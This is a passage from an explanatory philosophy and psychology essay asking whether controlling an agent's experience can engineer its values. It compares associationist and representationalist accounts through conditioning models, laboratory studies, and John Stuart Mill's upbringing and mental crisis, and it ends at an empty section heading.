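# Can an agent's values be engineered by controlling its experience? Associationist and representationalist accounts of thought compared

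## What the question asks: values, associations and representations

An agent's values are what it treats as worth pursuing or protecting. Parents, teachers, advertisers and governments all try to shape other people's values, mostly by arranging what those people experience. Whether someone with complete control over an agent's experience could fully determine its values depends at least partly on what a value is in the mind and what can change it. Philosophers and psychologists have developed two broad accounts of this. On the associationist account, a value is a learned link, for instance between the thought of honesty and a pleasant feeling, and only further learning of the same kind can change it. On the representationalist account, a value is a mental state with structured content, something like the thought that one ought not to deceive people, and information and argument can change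 it too.

Suppose two parents want their daughter to value honesty. While she is small, they hug her when she admits to breaking a cup and scold her when she blames the cat. When she is seven or eight, they begin to explain that people can't make plans with her if they can't rely on her word, and that anyone she lies to ends up making choices based on something false. By twelve she mostly tells the truth. It is far from obvious what she has acquired from her parents, or whether it came from the praise and blame or from the explanations.

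### Values, and changes in them

They may have given her no more than a liking for honesty. Honesty then has a positive valence for her, meaning that the thought of it feels pleasant, and lying has a negative one. She can have this liking without holding any opinion about honesty, just as people can dislike liquorice without holding any opinion about it.

A desire with content is something more. Philosophers count desires and beliefs as propositional attitudes, which are attitudes whose object can be stated in a "that" clause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* separates the two by direction of fit. A belief ought to fit the world, while the world ought to come to fit a desire. So there is always a fact about what would satisfy a desire, and small differences in what would satisfy it matter a good deal. The girl may want it to be the case that she does not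 deceive people, or that her parents never catch her doing so. In the kitchen, with both parents watching, these desires produce the same conduct and bring her the same praise and blame.

An endorsed commitment is a desire that she also approves of when she thinks it over. She would defend it to a friend who finds it priggish, and she regards a lie as a failure, not merely a risk. Philosophers disagree about what exactly makes a value an agent's own. She can hold any of these attitudes toward honesty as a final value, for its own sake, or as an instrumental value, because it leads to something else. If she values honesty only for the hugs it brings, she may lose interest in it when she learns that the hugs have stopped, even if nothing she values for its own sake has changed.

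Values also change in different ways. In value replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one about the same matter. At fifteen the girl makes friends who prize loyalty, and she now thinks she should cover for a friend's misdeeds instead of telling the truth about them. In value development, she comes to value kindness as well, and her honesty stays the same. In value refinement, the old value becomes more exact. At six she thought honesty meant never saying anything untrue, and fairy tales bothered her; at twelve she thinks it means not deceiving anyone, and they no longer bother her. If she lies because somebody is threatening her, only her conduct has changed, though an observer may find it hard to tell such suppression of a value from replacement. If she would have grown up honest under any upbringing, the value unfolded by itself and her parents did not install it.

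The claim that values can be engineered has at least three versions of increasing strength. The first is that experience can change some values, which almost nobody denies. The second is that a person who controls experience can durably install a value chosen in advance. Testing this in the girl's case would require observing her years later, away from home, when she could gain by lying. The third is that the controller can install any value at all, so that the same parents could just as successfully have raised her to prize deceit, or the number of red cars in the street. A single value that no training could install would refute the third claim but not the other two. An experiment in which people come to like a shape slightly better after an hour of seeing it paired with pleasant pictures would support the first claim, but would be weak evidence for the stronger ones.

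### Associationism as four theses

John Locke coined the phrase "association of ideas" in 1700, and association dominated English-speaking theories of mind until the middle of the twentieth century. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* treats associationism as a research programme rather than a single theory, because its followers have linked such different things. The eighteenth-century British empiricists linked ideas, conceived roughly as mental images. The twentieth-century behaviourists linked physical stimuli to bodily responses, and later writers have linked concepts, neurons or the units of artificial networks. All these versions hold that some psychological states come together more easily than others, partly because they have been paired before, with each pairing strengthening the link a little.

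The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* divides associationism into theses about learning, mental structure, transitions between thoughts, and implementation. A person can hold any of them without the rest.

According to the thesis about learning, thinkers learn by picking up which things go together. Experimenters study this as conditioning, which is learning that results from pairing one stimulus with another or an action with its consequence. In the standard example, the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov repeatedly sounded a bell and then gave a dog meat powder, until the dog salivated at the bell. The girl likewise comes to connect owning up with warmth because hugs follow her confessions.

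The thesis about mental structure concerns what she has in her head afterwards. Two mental states form an associative structure when activating one activates the other without any mental state in between, such as a remembered rule. The standard example is the thought of salt activating the thought of pepper. Many associationists add that, other things equal, the strength of such a link depends on how often the two things have gone together. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this view "Bare-Boned Association". On this view, the strength of the girl's links reflects her learning history, the sequence of experiences that caused her present psychological structure.

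A transition is the step from one thought to the next. In an associative transition, someone thinks that this coffee shop is cold, and then that Russia should annex Idaho, merely because she associates cold with Idaho. According to the thesis about implementation, the machinery of thought is a network of nodes joined by connections of varying strength, in a brain or a computer. Such a network can run a classical, rule-following program, and many philosophers think the brain is a network that does this. So even conclusive proof that the girl's brain is an associative network would not settle whether her honesty is an association.

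What the encyclopedia calls a "pure associationist" accepts all four theses, though perhaps nobody ever quite has. One mixed position, that associative learning can produce something other than an association, matters a great deal for the engineering of values. Suppose a father always makes dinner as soon as he gets home. His child may form a link between the thought that daddy is home and the idea of dinner. She may also acquire the conditional thought that if daddy is home, dinner will come soon. Similarly, a year of hugs may leave the girl with a pleasant feeling about owning up, or with the belief that if she owns up her parents will be pleased. With the belief, she can work out that there is no point in owning up to a grandmother who never hugs anyone.

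Associationists since Pavlov have recognised two ways of undoing an association. Extinction weakens a learned response by presenting the stimulus without what used to accompany it, as when the girl's confessions stop getting any reaction. Counterconditioning changes the response by pairing the stimulus with something of the opposite valence, as when her confessions meet with ridicule. Reasoning is not one of the two, and Locke already held that once a combination of ideas has settled, "it is not in the power of reason to help us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that offering someone $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper would not work either. Similarly, someone who has vomited after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, still feels nauseous at the smell after learning that the plate was poisoned and the fish was not the cause. If the girl's honesty is an association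 of this sort, her parents' explanations had no effect on it.

### Structured contents

Representationalists start from mental representations, which have a meaning or can be true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor analysed wanting something as standing in a particular psychological relation to a representation that means it. Philosophers who do not yet know what that relation consists in say that the representation is in the person's "desire box". The girl's desire box contains a representation meaning that she does not deceive people. The parts of this representation recur in her other thoughts, and its meaning depends on those parts and how they are combined. Fodor thought that such representations form something close to a language, with counterparts of "not" and "if". Porot and Mandelbaum note in the Open Encyclopedia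 of Cognitive Science that defenders of this language of thought now tend to treat it as a working hypothesis with rivals. The representationalist account of values requires propositional structure, which specifies how things are related, but not every detail of the hypothesis.

An association lacks that structure. Someone who associates green with toucans goes from one idea to the other, which is a fact about the order of events in her head, whereas someone who thinks that a certain toucan is green attributes a colour to a bird. How thoughts of this second sort could arise from associations alone is the old "problem of predication". In the girl's case, lying and punishment may go together in her mind because lying gets her punished, or because it has so often got her out of being punished. The association is the same in both cases, but she could draw a reason not to lie from the first history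 and a reason to lie from the second.

Structure also makes inference possible. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) uses an undemanding definition of inference from Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. A thinker moves from one mental state to another by inference when both states have language-like structure, a rule in the thinker's mental architecture applies to them because of that structure, and nothing else intervenes to cause the move. The thinker need not be conscious of the rule or able to state it. Suppose the girl thinks that if a remark would deceive someone, she ought not to make it. She notices that a half-truth would deceive her brother and concludes that she ought not to utter it, though no one has ever praised or blamed her for that half-truth. If she then learns that her brother already knows the facts, she loses her reason for the conclusion without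 any retraining.

But an account of thought can be both associationist and representationalist, as Hume's is. In *Of the connexion or association of ideas*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume described association as "a gentle force, which commonly prevails", by which the mind passes from one idea to others that resemble it, lie near it in space or time, or stand to it as cause or effect. Elsewhere in the book he asks whether, having seen Paris, he can form an idea that will "perfectly represent" its streets and houses, a question that makes sense only if ideas represent things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* counts ideas and impressions among what a representational theory of mind may posit.

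The behaviourist B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement, as an associationist would, but rejected representations. Experiences change people, he wrote in *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 7* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2020), but "they do not store copies of them as representations or rules". He also objected to the remark that Pavlov's dog associates the bell with food, since it was Pavlov who had associated them. Hume and Skinner agree about the power of past pairings but disagree about whether anything in the head represents anything.

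The two accounts of value therefore differ on whether a value is a bare link or a structured content open to inference. The British empiricists allowed complex ideas with meaningful parts, but logical structure played no significant role in their theory. Gottlieb and colleagues propose a practical test based on what can change a transition between thoughts. If only non-rational interventions can change it, the transition is associative. The same test can be applied to the girl's honesty by comparing how ridicule and a good argument affect it.

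Some philosophers doubt that association and inference are sharply distinct. Cameron Buckner, whose view Gottlieb and colleagues also describe, regards inference as a refined form of association. His example is a population of lions in the Selous Game Reserve that normally leave giraffes alone, because giraffes kick, but have learned to attack one that gets stuck in a sandy riverbed. The lions judge by similarity to past cases, without a formal rule, yet they treat the same animal as dangerous in one setting and as prey in another. If Buckner is right, sensitivity to circumstances is poor evidence of propositional structure, and values may differ by degrees in how much reasons can influence them.

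### Two conditional claims

This contrast might suggest that if minds are associative, whoever controls an agent's experience can give that agent any value, and that if values are structured representations, new associations cannot replace them.

The conditional about associative minds depends on more than associationism. It is appealing because, if the strength of a link reflects the learning history, whoever controls that history sets the strength, and the agent has no reasons with which to resist. But a person could believe that values are links and also that some links form readily in a given animal and others hardly at all. Pavlov thought that any natural phenomenon could be made to set off his dogs' salivation. Skinner's school made a similar assumption, that organisms have no innate principles guiding their learning and that a single general-purpose process does all of it (Gallistel,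 1998, *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*). Associationism doesn't require this assumption. The conditional also depends on what "associative" covers, since a controller can't work out how to make the girl honest from knowing only that her brain is a network.

The conditional about structured values rests on the thought that an associative link and a proposition are different kinds of thing. Suppose the girl changes schools, and her new classmates jeer whenever she tells a teacher the truth. After a term of this, she winces at the idea of owning up. Her wince does not contradict the thought that she ought not to deceive people, so perhaps she has acquired a new liking and kept an old commitment. But perhaps enough wincing would wear the commitment away, or start her looking for reasons to give it up. The conditional is a strong claim because its "cannot" rules out any such effect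 on the commitment.

The claim is also only about associations. Whoever controls everything the girl experiences controls the jeering, the books she reads and the arguments she hears, and could give her false evidence that honest people ruin their friends' lives. So even if her values are structured and pairing alone can't change them, someone else might still largely control them. Different parts of one mind could also fit different accounts. Her liking for honesty could be an associative link and her commitment to it a structured thought, so a method that changes the liking might not change the commitment.

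## How an associative learner acquires a value

A small child wants hugs but does not yet care about honesty. An associationist has to explain how someone who starts with a few bodily pleasures and pains could come to care about honesty, even for its own sake. The main explanation predates experimental psychology, and its early defenders often illustrated it with money.

### How a means becomes an end

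In a 1731 essay, the English clergyman John Gay observed that people at first want money for what it buys. They find money and pleasure together so often that they begin to connect the two directly, and some keep hoarding money when they no longer mean to buy anything. The physician David Hartley credited Gay with making him think about the power of association. In *Observations on Man* (1749), Hartley tried to give psychology axioms, as Newton had done for physics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he posited a single law of association, that ideas become linked when they occur together or in immediate succession. He thought feelings could pass along these links from one idea to the next, which he called transference. In his view, people's disinterested concern for others is real but grows out of feelings that were originally about themselves.

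John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, yet many people want to have it more than they want to spend it. He thought the same happens with power, fame and virtue. People first want to be virtuous because virtue brings pleasure and, especially, protects them from pain. Through this association they come to want it for itself, so an instrumental value becomes a final one. Mill thought the love of money often makes people harmful to others, while the love of virtue makes them a blessing to others, but he explained both loves in the same way. On this account, someone who wanted to engineer values would only have to choose which things accompany pleasure.

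Many things accompany pleasure, but people come to value only some of them. Misers love money but seldom love purses or shop counters, which have been present at just as many purchases. Hartley and Mill did not explain precisely how much each pairing with pleasure adds to a thing's value, or why some things gain so much more value than others. Psychologists later studied both questions in animals.

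### Pairings and consequences

Psychologists call Pavlov's meat powder an unconditioned stimulus, because it triggers a response without training, and his bell a conditioned stimulus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such learning "stimulus substitution", because the dog gives an old response to a new trigger and learns no new behaviour. Conditioning of this kind could make the thought of owning up feel pleasant to the girl, but it couldn't get her to own up for the first time.

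The American psychologist Edward Thorndike studied how animals learn by shutting cats in "puzzle boxes" that they could open, for instance by lifting a lever. The cats learned the action because it opened the door. Under Thorndike's law of effect (1911), a response followed by satisfaction becomes more likely in the same situation, and a response followed by discomfort becomes less likely. Under his law of exercise, a response also becomes more closely tied to a situation the more often the two occur together.

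Thorndike thought that learning linked a situation to a response. *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (Pearce and Bouton, 2001) reports that since about 1970 theorists have concentrated on links between one stimulus and another. The reason was partly practical, since the experimenter decides when the reward comes in Pavlov's procedure, whereas the animal decides in a puzzle box. Experiments also showed that a conditioned stimulus can activate a memory of what used to follow it. On Thorndike's account, the girl acquires a tendency to own up in kitchens. On the later account, the thought of owning up brings hugs to mind, and she may feel some of the warmth of the hug without having confessed.

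Skinner drew the most radical conclusion about value. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he held that to call a thing good is to classify it as a positive reinforcer, a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. Some things reinforce behaviour because of the species' evolutionary history, and others because they have accompanied reinforcers in the past. He paraphrased "you ought to tell the truth" as a prediction that, if other people's approval reinforces you, telling the truth will bring you reinforcement. If that is all the sentence means, someone who makes truth-telling reinforcing for the girl has given her the value, and there is no further question of whether she endorses it.

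A smoker who says that cigarettes are bad for him seems to be a counterexample to the definition, since cigarettes reinforce his smoking. Skinner could answer that smoking has some consequences that reinforce it now and others that punish it later, and that the man's words reflect the later ones. This is plausible for smoking, but less so for a man who condemns a habit of his that has no bad consequences for him and that everyone around him admires. The definition also explains little unless a psychologist can identify reinforcers before seeing their effect on behaviour, as the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in his 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*.

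### How much each pairing teaches

By the late 1960s several experimenters had found that two stimuli could occur together many times without the animal learning much about their relationship. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, then both at Yale, brought these findings under one equation, which they presented at a conference in 1969 and published in 1972. In Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, it ranks among the most influential models in experimental psychology. The equation gives the change in the strength of a cue's link to an outcome on one trial:

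ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the associative strength of the cue, or how strongly the animal expects the outcome when the cue appears, and ΔV is the change in V on this trial. α and β are learning rates between 0 and 1. α depends on the salience of the cue, such as the brightness of a light, and β depends on the outcome. λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, so it is higher for a large meal than for a crumb, and it is zero if no outcome occurs. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial. The bracketed term, λ − ΣV, is therefore a prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected from all the cues together.

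Suppose that αβ is 0.3, that λ is 1, and that a new tone comes before food five times.

| Pairing | V before | Prediction error | Change in V | V after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

Each pairing closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap. The fifth meal is as good as the first, but the animal learns about a quarter as much from it because by then it largely expects the meal.

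V alone is not a value, because a tone that comes before an electric shock also gets a high V. To use the equation for values, an associationist has to add that a cue takes on the valence of what it predicts, so that a reliable sign of food becomes pleasant and a reliable sign of shock unpleasant. This is a natural addition, and much of the theory's relevance to values depends on it.

The sum in the bracket explains blocking, an effect Leon Kamin discovered in rats. He followed one stimulus with a foot shock until the rats had learned to expect the shock. He then presented that stimulus together with a second one, followed by the same shock, and the rats learned very little about the second. Kamin proposed that animals learn from an event only to the extent that it surprises them.

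If a light of equal salience accompanies the tone after the five pairings above, the animal's total expectation is already 0.83, so the error is 0.17 and the light gains only 0.05 on the first trial. The tone gains the same amount as the light on every trial, so the light can get only half of the remaining 0.17, or about 0.08, however long the pairings continue. Five pairings without the tone would have taken the light to 0.83.

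If this carries over to the girl, what she learns from the hugs depends on what she has already learned. Suppose that before she first confesses to something, she knows well that her mother always smiles just before hugging anyone. When she confesses, her mother smiles and hugs her. The smile already predicts the hug, so on this theory the confession gains hardly any warmth of its own. She would have learned more from the same confession and hug if her mother's hugs had been harder to predict. A controller who starts at birth could plan for this, but one who takes over when the child is seven would need to know her history.

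Hugging a daughter for owning up should teach her less if her parents also hug her all day long. Rescorla argued in 1967 that conditioning depends on the correlation between two events, not just on their being paired. The Rescorla-Wagner equation accounts for this by treating the surroundings as a cue. The kitchen and the parents themselves come to predict hugs, so owning up becomes only weakly associated with them.

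A cue can also acquire a negative strength without accompanying anything bad. Suppose owning up reliably brings her hugs except when a certain uncle is visiting. The first time she owns up while he is there, her expectation of a hug is near 1 but she gets none, so the error is about −1 and the uncle's V drops from 0 to about −0.3. If V carries valence, she starts to dislike him.

Further rewards can even weaken an association that earlier rewards built. The textbook chapters *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* illustrate this with a barista who usually gets a dollar from each of two customers. One day the two come in together and leave a single dollar. She expected two, so she now expects less from each of them. Experimenters find the same effect in animals when they train two cues separately, then present them together with the same reward that each cue brought alone. The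 animals' response to each cue weakens, although every trial ended in a reward.

Most of this evidence comes from food and shocks, but Siegel and Allan also describe an experiment on liking. Participants believed they were talking with strangers they could not see, and the experimenters measured how quickly they started a conversation with a particular stranger. Their attraction to this stranger depended on whether others they already found attractive were present. The experimenters compared this to conditioning and wrote "attraction equations" based on Rescorla and Wagner's. The analogy is rather loose, since people may simply compare strangers with each other.

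The equation also has well-known failures. If an experimenter plays a tone many times with nothing after it before pairing it with food, the animal learns the pairing more slowly. The equation predicts that the early trials have no effect, because the animal expected nothing and got nothing, so there was no error to learn from. The equation also fails when an animal first learns that a tone and a light together bring food, and afterwards that the tone alone does. The animal's response to the light then weakens, though the light was absent in the second stage and the equation only changes the strengths of cues that are present.

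*Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* explains both failures by supposing that the learner tracks its uncertainty about each link. Every encounter with a cue reduces the uncertainty, and the learning rate falls with it. If the initial uncertainty about a link is as large as the random variation in the reward, the learning rate is 1/2 on the first trial, 1/3 on the second and 1/4 on the third. An animal that has repeatedly heard the tone with nothing following it is fairly sure that the tone means nothing, so later pairings change its estimate less. An animal that learned about the tone and light together also records that the more credit one deserves, the less the other does, so evidence about the tone changes its estimate of the light. This looks a lot like reasoning by elimination. An associationist can probably still claim it, although it is far from what Locke meant by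 association, because the model uses only arithmetic on the strengths of links and has no counterpart of "not" or "if".

Under this model, someone trying to engineer values can make a new thing attractive more easily than one the learner has often met without consequence, and each further experience changes the learner less than the one before.

### How value reaches earlier cues

Money is seldom pleasant in itself, and neither is a good school report for a child. Both lead to pleasant things only after several steps. In second-order conditioning, an experimenter first pairs a light with food, then pairs a tone with the light without giving food. The animal begins to respond to the tone, even though the tone has never come before food. Rescorla and Wagner's basic equation can't explain this, because λ is zero on every trial with the tone.

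Temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science that has also become a theory of animal learning, does explain it. The learner tries to predict all the reward still to come, counting later rewards for less. At each moment it computes an error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

and changes V(now) by ηδ. Here r is the reward received now, V(now) is the reward the learner expects from its present situation onwards, and V(next) is the same for the situation that follows. γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and η is a learning rate. The important term is γV(next). A situation gains value if it leads to a situation the learner already values, even when no reward has arrived. If γ is zero, so that the learner cares only about the present moment, the rule becomes the same as Rescorla and Wagner's. Neuroscientists think that the brain chemical dopamine carries an error signal of roughly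 this kind.

In a new experiment with η = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the light has a value of 0.83 after five pairings with food. The first time a tone comes before the light, the error at the tone is 0.9 × 0.83, or about 0.75, and the tone's value rises from 0 to 0.22. If food keeps following the light, the tone's value climbs towards 0.9. Another sound that came before the tone could then acquire value from it. This is roughly Hartley's transference, with a number for each step.

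The miser is harder to account for. If the experimenter never gives food again, the light loses 30 per cent of its value on every trial. The tone's value at first keeps rising, to 0.31 and then 0.33, because the light still has some value to pass on. It then falls to 0.31 and 0.27, and eventually to nothing. Similarly, with more pairings of this kind, animals stop responding to the second-order cue as a sign of food, and it can even become a sign that no food is coming. So the value that temporal-difference learning gives to a means is a stored forecast of what the means will bring. The forecast can outlast its justification for a while, because the learner has to go through the sequence without the reward before the forecast changes. Meanwhile, the learner behaves as though it valued the means for its own sake. Mill made a stronger claim about money and virtue. He thought the miser's love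 of money had become independent of what money brings, and nothing in the learning rule would produce that independence.

An associationist can reply that the disappointing sequence seldom occurs in real life. Money keeps buying things, and honest people mostly keep getting some approval, so the forecast never fails badly enough to fade. This may well be true of many people, but then their love of honesty depends on continued support. A controller who wanted the girl's love of honesty to last would have to keep providing approval or place her in a community that did.

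### Fears and likings in the laboratory

In *Conditioned Emotional Reactions* (1920), John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, and Rosalie Rayner reported their attempt to create an emotion in an infant they called Albert. When he was about nine months old, they first showed him a white rat, a rabbit, a dog and other things, none of which frightened him. When he was eleven months old, they showed him the rat again and, just as he touched it, struck a steel bar behind his head with a hammer. After seven such pairings over two sessions a week apart, Albert cried at the sight of the rat alone and crawled away. Five days later he also shrank from the rabbit, the dog and a fur coat, but still played with his blocks.

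Watson and Rayner's experiment on Albert is very weak evidence for durable control. They had one subject and no comparison infant, and they judged his fear by watching him. When his reaction to the rat weakened after some days, they struck the bar again to strengthen it. They also struck it while showing him the rabbit and the dog, so his later fear of them is little evidence of how fear spreads. On the first trials the noise came when Albert reached out, so he may have learned that touching the rat had a bad consequence, which is closer to Thorndike's kind of learning than Pavlov's. A month after the last pairing, he let the rat crawl towards him before he pulled away. Watson and Rayner nevertheless expected such reactions to last for life, but Albert left the hospital and they never tested him again.

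Four years later, in *Behaviorism*, Watson guaranteed that, given a dozen healthy infants and a world of his own design to raise them in, he could take any one at random and make him a doctor, a lawyer, an artist, a merchant, or even a beggar or a thief, whatever the child's talents and ancestry. People often quote this boast without the next sentence, which starts "I am going beyond my facts and I admit it". Those facts included seven pairings of a rat with a noise. Watson added that his opponents had been going beyond their facts for thousands of years. His guarantee was also about occupations, and a man he had trained as a lawyer might be good at the work but find no value in it. To guarantee the same for values, Watson would have had to claim that a controller can install any value.

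Better evidence comes from evaluative conditioning, which psychologists have studied in thousands of adults. In the typical procedure, as Schmidt and De Houwer (2012) describe it, an experimenter repeatedly shows one neutral picture with a smiling face and another with an angry face. Participants afterwards rate the first picture more positively. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) combined 214 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.52 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.466 to 0.582), or about half a standard deviation. If two groups' ratings followed bell curves this far apart, the average rating in the higher group would exceed about 70 per cent of the ratings in the lower group.

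Pairings do create likings, at least in laboratories, and the effect is moderate on average but varies a lot. Hofmann and colleagues attributed about 70 per cent of the variation in results to real differences between studies rather than chance. The effect was larger when participants were aware of which stimulus went with which, and smaller when the pleasant or unpleasant stimulus appeared too briefly for them to notice it, so a controller working in secret should expect weaker results. The role of awareness has also led psychologists to ask whether the pairings work through beliefs. Participants who notice the pairings may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find and answer accordingly. Self-reported liking did show larger effects than indirect measures, although a real change in liking could produce the same pattern.

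Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) cite an experiment in which liking grew with the number of pairings and levelled off after about 20. Rescorla and Wagner's equation predicts a curve of this shape, though other theories do too. With αβ at 0.2, a cue would have 99 per cent of its final strength by the twentieth pairing. The levelling off suggests that a controller can't make up for a small effect simply by repeating the procedure a thousand times.

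*A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects* reports an experiment in which participants rated stimuli before and after a learning phase. Ratings of the paired stimuli moved towards the valence of their partners, and moved further upwards than downwards. Ratings of the unpaired stimuli also changed. The most liked became less liked and the most disliked became less disliked, because extreme first ratings tend to be partly accidental. Such drift can look like a small effect of pairing, so the unpaired stimuli were needed to tell how much of the change came from the pairings.

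Effects are smaller when researchers try to change existing likes and dislikes. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), a meta-analysis of attempts to change existing attitudes and behaviour, combined 505 effects from 23,845 participants and found an average of g = 0.21, on nearly the same scale as d. With an effect of this size, the average member of the higher group would exceed only about 58 per cent of the lower one. Effects were smaller after a delay than immediately after the pairings, and there was some sign of publication bias towards positive results, so the true average may be even lower. The two meta-analyses also differ in their topics and measures, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.21 is not a clean estimate of how much harder it is to change a liking than to create one. Still, a smaller effect on existing attitudes is what one would expect if earlier learning limits later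 learning.

Moran, Nudler and Bar-Anan (2023), in *Evaluative Conditioning*, regard the relevance of these findings to everyday life as one of the most important open questions in the field. A slightly higher rating for a picture shows liking only in a very weak sense, and few of these experiments ask participants to give anything up for the picture. The closest thing to evidence that a controller can durably install a chosen value that someone lives by is biographical.

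### The education of John Stuart Mill

Few parents can have controlled a child's experience as closely, or with as explicit a plan, as James Mill, the father of John Stuart Mill. He was an associationist psychologist and a follower of Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher who judged laws and conduct by their effect on general happiness. He taught his son at home, largely apart from other boys, and started him on Greek when he was three. In his *Autobiography*, John Stuart Mill recalls his father's doctrine that education should form the strongest possible associations of pleasure with whatever benefits humanity and of pain with whatever harms it.

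For some years it seemed to work. At fifteen Mill read Bentham and decided to be "a reformer of the world", and he found his happiness in that aim. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty and in low spirits, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, and realised that he would not. For months afterwards almost nothing gave him pleasure, and he doubted that he could bear to live like this for more than a year.

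Mill's explanation was associationist. His teachers had relied on praise and blame, reward and punishment. He believed these could create desires and aversions strong enough to last a lifetime, if the teachers began early and never let up. But he thought such associations had "something artificial and casual" about them, because no natural tie connects the pleasure with the thing. Analysis, the habit of taking ideas apart to see which really belong together, separates those that have merely occurred together. It strengthens the links between causes and effects and weakens the links that are only a matter of feeling. He therefore called it "a perpetual worm at the root both of the passions and of the virtues". To survive, the associations would have had to become practically unbreakable before he began to analyse, and his father had taught him to analyse extraordinarily early.

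If John Stuart Mill was right, thinking can undo an associative value, which Locke's remark about the powerlessness of reason does not allow for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Mill held that one association can be stronger than another by being more permanent or by operating with more certainty. His son's love of humanity had operated reliably for five years but was not permanent. A controller who wants a loyal follower could perhaps keep him from analysing anything, but James Mill wanted a reformer who could think, and he trained the capacity for analysis that his son later blamed for undoing the values he had been taught.

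There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Mill lost his pleasure in nearly everything, including music, which he had loved since childhood and which his father's praise had presumably not taught him to love. A general loss of pleasure looks more like what a doctor would now call depression than the failure of one set of associations. Mill was also using the theory most familiar to him. Mazlish, in *Mental Crisis*, points out that Mill was deeply involved in writing his father's book on associationist psychology throughout the crisis, and describes the episode as a kind of "growing pain".

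Mill says that even during the crisis he never wavered in the conviction that happiness is the test of all rules of conduct. He still believed that sympathy and concern for humanity were the surest sources of happiness, but knowing that a feeling would make him happy did not give him the feeling. That winter he went on writing and delivering speeches at his debating society from habit. In the terms used for the girl's honesty, he had kept something like an endorsed commitment and lost the liking that had accompanied it. An associationist could say that the conviction was one more association, better protected than the others. But that would not explain why analysis removed the pleasure and not the belief, unless the belief had some support that the pleasure lacked.

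The gloom began to lift about half a year later, when Mill read a scene in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel in which Marmontel, still a boy, promises his family that he will take his dead father's place. Mill wept, and concluded that he could still feel. In 1828 he read Wordsworth's poems and found a pleasure in nature and ordinary human feeling that he decided even the most confirmed habit of analysis could not threaten. Mill's father had planned neither experience. Mill came upon the scene in Marmontel by accident and picked up the Wordsworth out of curiosity.

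## Why the same experience does not teach every learner the same value

Concluding that any value can be taught because values are learned requires assuming that a learner can link anything it notices with any outcome about equally well. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* describes this assumption, the equipotentiality principle, as an early one in conditioning research. Some of the first strong evidence against it came from research on radiation.

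### Sickness, shock and sweet water

In the 1950s the American psychologist John Garcia looked for effects of low doses of radiation on rats. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, recounts that Garcia found hardly any, except that the rats drank less when they were in the radiation chamber. Only there did their water come from plastic bottles instead of glass ones, and Garcia suspected that they were tasting the plastic. When he and his colleagues flavoured the water in the chamber with saccharin, the rats drank much less of it.

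Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, compared taste with other cues. Every time a rat licked a drinking spout, it tasted saccharin and set off a light and a noise. Radiation or a lithium injection then made some rats ill, while others got a shock to the feet. After several such trials, Garcia and Koelling tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water much more than the "bright, noisy" water. The shocked rats did the reverse, even though all the rats had experienced the cues together by licking the spout.

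The Rescorla-Wagner equation can't produce this reversal. Two cues on the same trial share the prediction error and the learning rate β, so they gain strength in proportion to their saliences, α. If taste gains more than light when illness follows, taste must have the higher α, and then it should also gain more when shock follows. An associationist can repair the equation by giving each cue-outcome pair its own learning rate. But the equation doesn't supply those rates, so researchers have to discover them for each species.

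How long a delay an animal can learn across also depends on which two events it is linking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rats can link a taste with nausea that begins up to 12 hours later. Domjan says nobody has found learning over delays of even four to six hours in other situations.

Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. Some referees complained that it had too many treatments, others that it had too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Again, shock made the rats avoid pellets of a certain size, while illness made them avoid a certain taste.

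A better objection was that neither experiment had a control group. Illness might make rats wary of tastes for a while, and shock might make them wary of lights and noises, without the rats linking the cue to the outcome. Miller and Domjan found that this does happen but soon wears off. They then gave each rat a single pairing of either light or saccharin with either illness or shock. A day later they gave it the other unpleasant outcome alone, so all these rats had experienced both. Four days after that, the rats could drink from a spout that produced their cue or from one that gave plain water. Those that had received light with shock or saccharin with illness drank almost nothing from the spout with the cue. Rats given the other two pairings showed no detectable learning.

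Domjan's group found a similar pattern in one-day-old rats, using a cardboard floor instead of a light because newborn rats can't see. Rats of that age have hardly had time to learn that bad food makes them sick, so the bias is probably inherited. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen papers that report complete experiments of this kind, five of them from his own group. Those are few studies for such a famous effect, though the later experiments are well controlled.

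A controller can still make a rat avoid a light by using shock, but must choose a punishment that suits what the rat is meant to avoid.

### Animals that drifted back

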